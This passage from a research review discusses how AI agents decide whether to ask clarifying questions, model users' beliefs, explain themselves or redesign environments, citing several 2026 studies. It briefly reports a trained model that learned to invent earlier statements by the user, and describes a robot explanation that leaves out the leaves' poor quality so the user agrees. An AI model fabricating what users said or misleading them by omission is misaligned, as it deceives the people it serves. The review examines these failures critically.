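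2. The model writes five possible questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user who fits each hypothesis. It then updates the hypotheses, writes the answer it would give next and estimates how good that answer would be.
4. It averages these estimates using the weights and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply. If the best question is worth more than answering immediately, the agent asks it and repeats the process. Otherwise, it answers.

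One of the test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning the older film and 0.3 to the remake, a correct answer scores 1, and asking a question and getting a reply subtracts 0.1. Naming Gwenn immediately has an expected score of 0.7. Asking which film the user means has an expected score of 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the probability for the older film were 0.95, the agent should answer immediately.

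The result changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction also costs 0.1. With the original weights, answering immediately is now worth

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97,

which is better than asking first. But a mistake with a bank account costs more than a few words. If putting it right costs 2, acting immediately is worth only 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 2) = 0.4, and the agent should ask.

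A common alternative is to choose the question with the highest **information gain**, the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. This can lead to useless questions. The agent may have no idea whether the user saw the film at home or in a cinema, but the answer wouldn't change which actor it names. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of their method that uses information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, this version gave answers of similar quality to the original method's when the first answer was final, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

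The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with language models playing the user and grading the answers. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the agent couldn't revise its answer.

| Method | Average questions | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
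| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent, 20 samples per step | 5.63 | 0.564 |
| Agent that already has the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR recovered up to about half of the gap between answering immediately and already having the answer. The agent with 20 samples per step scored slightly higher, but it processed more than three times as much text. When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR with the largest budget asked 2.58 questions instead of 5.57 and received 1.27 corrections, so it needed less input from the user overall.

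The second test involved cooking for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that agent. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half, nearly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked about one-eleventh as many questions.

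Letting ordinary agents use more computation before responding didn't have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these agents tended to ask fewer questions and that their answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the agents used the extra computation mostly to try to write a better answer, and little of it to decide whether to ask.

Instead of asking a question, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several interpretations in one long answer, for example by naming the Santa from each version of a film. It scored higher than the methods that asked questions, though the grading didn't penalise length. Covering several interpretations is a reasonable way to answer a question about films, but an agent paying the rent has to choose between paying today and paying at the end of the month.

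In another test, the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the agent's requests for clarification with replies such as "I don't remember exactly". REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when the first answer was final, even though its model of the user didn't allow for such replies. But REVOIR plans only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

### Preferences without beliefs

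REVOIR models what the user wants but not what they believe about the world. Each hypothesis describes an intent or a set of preferences. The formula for the user's replies depends on that intent and on the actual state of the world, so it cannot represent a user who is wrong about the state. The agent might still ask whether the user wants good leaves, because a language model can draw on the general fact that people care about tea. But it cannot infer that this user left them out because of a false belief.

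Beliefs can change whether a question is worth asking. Suppose half of all users want good leaves and the rest don't mind. Users who want them and know about the poor ones mention it 90% of the time, while users who don't know about the poor ones never mention it. A user asks only for tea. An agent that assumes everyone knows about the poor leaves puts the chance that this user wants good ones at

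0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%.

An agent that allows for a 50% chance that the user doesn't know about them gets a different result. A user who wants good leaves would then leave them out 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 55% of the time, and the chance becomes

0.55 / (0.55 + 1) ≈ 35%.

Suppose the right tea is worth 1 and the wrong tea 0, fetching the good leaves subtracts 0.4, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. For the agent that ignores the user's beliefs, using the poor leaves has an expected value of 0.91 and asking has 0.86, so it makes the tea without asking. For the agent that considers those beliefs, the values are 0.65 for using the poor leaves and 0.76 for asking, so it asks. Both agents use value of information correctly, but only the second allows for the possibility that the user didn't mention something because they didn't know they needed to.

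REVOIR could probably include such beliefs, since its hypotheses are in ordinary language. A hypothesis could be "wants good leaves and thinks there are no others" instead of just "wants good leaves". The agent would interpret the request using the belief and decide what to do based on the actual kitchen. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't try this. Sikes and Sreedharan provide the user's beliefs but don't calculate what each question is worth.

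*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) also deals only with preferences. Its method, CAPE, uses many users' complete preferences to learn which ones tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The agent asks a new user up to five questions, choosing each by information gain, and predicts the preferences it hasn't asked about. Bose and colleagues call the learned pattern a "world model", but it describes how preferences vary between people, not what anyone believes about the world.

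CAPE's answers matched 80.8% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions. Most of the improvement came from information about which preferences go together, while adapting the questions to earlier answers saved about one question per conversation. The simulated users gave only minimal replies. When Bose and colleagues made them more talkative, the trained model learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them, though a real person would be more likely to object.

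The same approach might work for beliefs. A user who thinks the robot can climb a ladder may also think it can carry a full tray upstairs, so one answer could help the agent predict several mistakes. To learn such patterns, the agent would need data on what many people believe about the same robot.

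## Asking real people, and correcting their beliefs instead

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithms treat the user as an oracle that always answers correctly. A real user can match an oracle only if they already have a view on every fluent, understand the question and answer it correctly. Simulated users can be designed to do this, although the one in Sikes and Sreedharan's tests still gave some wrong answers. Two studies from 2026 put questions to real people, one to examine how well they answer and the other to examine what they do afterwards.

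### Telling people what a question is for

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot that learns from demonstrations. Someone showing it how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug far from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. Such a demonstration has much the same effect as an incomplete request, though the cause is limited attention rather than a false belief about the robot.

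The robot scores a route by adding up features, such as the route's distance from the laptop, each multiplied by a weight the robot has to learn. It first sorts the features into three groups: those taught well in the demonstrations, those neglected in them, and those that don't matter for the task. It uses patterns in the demonstrations to find the neglected features and a language model to identify the irrelevant ones.

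A standard method would start from the weights the demonstrations suggest and ask whichever question has the highest information gain. But the demonstrations can make the robot confident about a wrong weight, and it then wastes its early questions correcting the mistake. Merker and colleagues replace this starting point with an **informed prior**, which treats each group differently:

- **Well taught**: keep the estimate from the demonstrations.
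- **Neglected**: discard the estimate and treat all weights as equally plausible.
- **Irrelevant**: hold the weight close to zero.

Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0.6 for distance from the laptop and −0.3 for distance from the person, which would mean the user likes having hot coffee nearby. The informed prior keeps the 0.6 and drops the −0.3. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the weight for distance from the person, so the question with the highest information gain compares two routes that differ in how close they come to the person.

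The robot can also explain its question by naming the neglected feature and asking the user to focus on it. It assumes that the probability of the user choosing route A over route B is

e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)), where U(A) = Σ βₗ × wₗ × φₗ(A).

Here φₗ(A) is the amount of feature l on route A, wₗ is its weight, and βₗ is how much the user attends to it. βₗ is the same for every feature when there is no explanation, and zero for all but the neglected features when there is one.

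In simulations where the robot sorted the features itself, the informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Merker and colleagues also tested the informed prior on 12 people. Each person tried both the standard and informed priors, with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions after demonstrations that had neglected the laptop and ten after ones that had neglected the person.

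Both the prior and the explanation helped the robot learn the right reward. Partial eta squared, which compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left unexplained, was 0.92 for the prior and 0.87 for the explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with using neither, the average improvement was 1.36 standard deviations with the prior alone, 1.55 with the explanation alone and 5.84 with both, which is more than the two separate improvements combined. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100, but participants didn't clearly prefer having them.

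These effects are very large, partly because little else varied and everyone started from the same simulated demonstrations. The researchers also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in every combination, so it again began with knowledge about the user's input that it would normally have to find out. In the simulations, wrongly listing a well-taught feature as neglected made the robot discard good information and ask for it again. Failing to list a neglected feature is probably worse, because the robot would stay confident about a wrong weight and have little reason to ask about it.

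The researchers also told participants the four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright, and showed them three good routes. The study therefore tests whether people can apply goals they have just been given, not whether they know their own. The robot still learned much more when it added a one-sentence explanation to its questions. Some of this improvement probably comes from the program, which also chooses and interprets questions differently when it gives an explanation. But if the wording of a question affects how useful the answer is, the robot can't assume that users always answer correctly.

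Some participants also found it hard to consider one feature at a time. One wasn't sure how much priority to give it over the others, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. A related problem appeared in the simulations, where explanations helped at first but the benefit then shrank if the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. From answers about distance from the person, the robot can't learn how much of that distance to give up to stay further from the laptop. A yes-or-no question about a fluent has the same limit.

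### What people do after answering

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an assistant's questions change how carefully people check the result. In the study, 180 people used an assistant that either answered immediately or asked two questions first. Each person completed three of six scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

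Every scenario involved three decisions, each with a stated requirement and an unstated preference. The lock, for example, had to be in place within a week, and the unstated preference was whether the user wanted to install it themselves. GPT-5 wrote three questions for each of the 18 decisions. Two researchers rated all 54 on whether they would reveal a preference that mattered to the recommendation, and kept the best one for each decision. The assistant asked about two of the three decisions in each scenario.

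Each participant saw three replies that the researchers had prepared in advance. One was sound, and the other two each broke one requirement. The assistant always respected the answers to its questions. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves got a plan for doing so, but in a faulty reply the lock took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
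| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions served their main purpose, reducing the share of replies that people wanted to change because of a personal preference from 19% to 11%. Some of the extra acceptance was therefore justified. But people also accepted more faulty replies, especially when the fault was in a decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those replies, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They also pointed out the fault less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

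Ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question made people feel that a particular decision was settled, without changing their overall opinion of the assistant. Another possibility is that people saw their own choice in the reply and read that part less closely. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't show how people react when an assistant asks a question and then ignores the answer, which Zheng and colleagues leave to future research.

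This matters for an agent with an incomplete list of possible wishes. If the list leaves out the dirty cup, the user has to notice it themselves, and a question about the tea may make them look less carefully. The evidence is indirect, because the faults were in written plans that nobody had to live with, and a dirty cup is easier to spot than a late delivery date.

### People with no settled goal

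The oracle also assumes that the user has a true goal before the agent asks about it. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, is among those who doubt this. He argues that people have partial models of the world, each with clear preferences about familiar situations. In his view, they have no overall goal until someone works one out by combining these preferences.

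In his example, an AI system asks a person what they really want. They answer "money" and, when asked, say they're sure. A system that assumes people know their true goal would then pursue money at the expense of everything else. A system that allows for partial models would ask about situations in which money no longer brings its usual benefits, such as whether they would want to be rich if they couldn't buy anything and everyone despised them.

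Mechergui and Sreedharan's question about tea without water similarly describes a possibility the user hadn't considered. Armstrong's objection therefore applies to treating the answer as a report of an already fixed preference, more than to asking the question. If people form a preference when they hear the question, the order of the questions could change the result. For example, a user who has just heard about the poor leaves may insist on good ones. If the robot first mentions that fetching the good leaves will take an hour, they may not mind the poor ones.

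One reply is that the agent doesn't need a complete goal, because the user only has to recognise an acceptable outcome. This is a good reply for ordinary tasks. Someone who can't say in general what tea they like can still tell whether they would drink a particular cup, and if they would accept several kinds, the robot can make any of them.

But people don't always notice problems. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot study, each of 21 participants saw one reply that broke a requirement and one that misreported a fact from its sources. Six identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error. People also don't always fix the problems they notice. In the main study, they left the faulty part of the reply unchanged 24% of the time when they later said they had noticed the fault, and 90% of the time when they had only suspected that something was wrong.

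The reply also depends on the user judging a whole outcome, whereas the planning agent asks about one fluent at a time. Suppose the user wants either milk or lemon in their tea and doesn't mind which. If the agent asks whether the tea must contain milk, and then whether it must contain lemon, the correct answer is no both times. The user could answer correctly and still get plain tea, which they don't want. The true goal in the planning work is a list of fluents that must all be true, so it can't express "one or the other" unless someone adds a fluent for it. Showing the user the planned result would reveal the mistake.

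Recognition also gives little guidance in unfamiliar situations, where a person's partial models may disagree. The person might approve an outcome when it is described to them and regret it later, or approve it in one wording and reject it in another. An agent could ask in several ways and look for disagreement, but then it would have to decide which answer counts.

### Explaining the agent so that the user can restate the request

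The agent can correct a false belief instead of working around it. If the robot tells the user that it can't climb ladders and can reach only poor leaves, the user may ask it to use a stool, or decide to have coffee. The user then states the missing goal themselves, without going through a list of fluents.

Model reconciliation, the method used to explain why the Fetch robot tucks in its arm, is a formal way to choose such corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish explanations that correct the user's beliefs about every action in the plan from those that make the fewest corrections needed for the plan to look best to the user. The first kind can include irrelevant details and still leave the user thinking there was a better plan.

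But this method justifies a plan, which may not help someone improve a request. Suppose the user believes that the good leaves are the only ones in the house and asks for tea. The robot plans to use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. To make this plan look best, it only has to mention that there are leaves there. Their quality doesn't affect whether the plan produces tea, so the robot can omit that they are poor, and the user agrees and gets bad tea.

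If the user already knows about the poor leaves, using them looks like the best way to fulfil the request, and the robot doesn't have to explain anything. Judging plans against the true goal could avoid both failures, but the agent doesn't know the true goal. A better explanation would compare outcomes. The robot could simulate the user's plan in the mental model, compare the outcome with that of its own plan, and report the differences: the tea will come from poorer leaves, and the ladder will stay where it is.

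The agent can also combine explaining with doing what the user expects. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) studies how to compromise between choosing a plan close to the expected one and explaining a plan that isn't. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) combines the two approaches in one framework. In the kitchen, the robot might fetch the good leaves with a stool and explain only that it can't climb.

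Explaining can also reveal the agent's mistakes. Model reconciliation assumes that the agent's model is correct, but *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that an explanation may lead someone to report an error in it. If the robot says it can reach only the poor leaves, the user might reply that they moved the good ones to a lower shelf yesterday. They might not mention this if the robot instead asked whether they want good leaves.

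### Changing the surroundings

In an environment design paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan change the agent's environment rather than the user's beliefs. An earlier version, *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, gives the example of a greenhouse worker who asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The worker expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know it can use a hose. The robot sprays water everywhere, the hot lamps shatter, and the sparks set the plants on fire. Removing the hose or covering the lamps beforehand would have prevented this.

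Goal state divergence is the set of fluents that are true in the expected ending or the actual one, but not both. In a simplified greenhouse, the endings might be:

- **Expected**: the plants are watered, the lamps are intact, the pail has been used.
- **Actual**: the plants are watered, the hose has been used, there is a fire.

The divergence contains four fluents, all except "the plants are watered". The measure weights each difference equally, so using the hose counts as much as the fire.

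The designer usually doesn't know which plan the user has in mind. The method therefore considers every plan the user might expect and every plan the agent might follow, and finds the smallest and largest possible divergence between them. It then searches for the fewest changes that bring both below chosen limits, trying single changes first, then pairs, and so on. It keeps only changes that allow the two plans' endings to match exactly, then checks whether the largest divergence is below its limit.

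If the largest divergence is zero, the agent is certain to produce the expected ending. But this is very hard to achieve, because the plans can differ even when the user understands the robot perfectly. If the robot could leave the pail by the door or by the bench, the user might expect one and get the other. The method also includes absurdly long plans, so moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse doesn't reduce the largest divergence, because the robot could still fetch it. Only removing the hose would reduce it, although moving it might be enough in practice.

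In the preprint's tests on 25 planning problems in five domains, the algorithm took about 4 to 118 seconds, compared with 18 to 454 seconds for a simpler search through the possible changes. No users took part, so the tests don't show whether people would be happier with the results.

### When a question costs more

Questions take time on every job, explanations take time once per worker, and changes to the environment take time only once. Suppose ten workers each ask the robot to water the plants 20 times. Asking a ten-second question each time takes 2,000 seconds in total, explaining the hose to each worker for two minutes takes 1,200, and spending 15 minutes removing the hose takes 900. With one worker and five jobs, the totals are 50, 120 and 900 seconds, so asking is fastest.

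A robot that remembers each worker's answer needs only 100 seconds to ask all ten, so asking is again the fastest option. An explanation is then worthwhile mainly if the false belief affects several kinds of request. A worker who understands what the robot can do with a hose may word many other instructions better, whereas an answer about watering doesn't help with cleaning the floor. Removing the hose would also hinder the robot if it needs the hose for other jobs.

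Explaining and changing the environment don't require the agent to know the true goal, but the formal methods for both take the mental model as given. To choose a short explanation, the agent has to know which relevant facts the user has wrong. If it wrongly assumes that the worker knows about the hose, it will leave the hose out. To choose a change to the environment, the agent has to know which plans the worker considers possible, though not which one they will follow. The preprint suggests that this may be easier when workers have used an earlier version of the robot, because their beliefs will probably reflect what that version could do. It applies each change to both the user's model and the agent's, so it assumes that the user finds out about the change.

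Simpler versions need to know less about the person. A bank's chatbot can state the amount, the account and the date before every payment without knowing what the customer believes, because a payment has only a few important details. A robot that listed every fact about the kitchen before making tea would be tiresome, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that we shouldn't count on people checking the whole list. Covers on the heat lamps will protect them whether or not the worker knows about the hose, so the designer only has to know that nobody wants the lamps to break.
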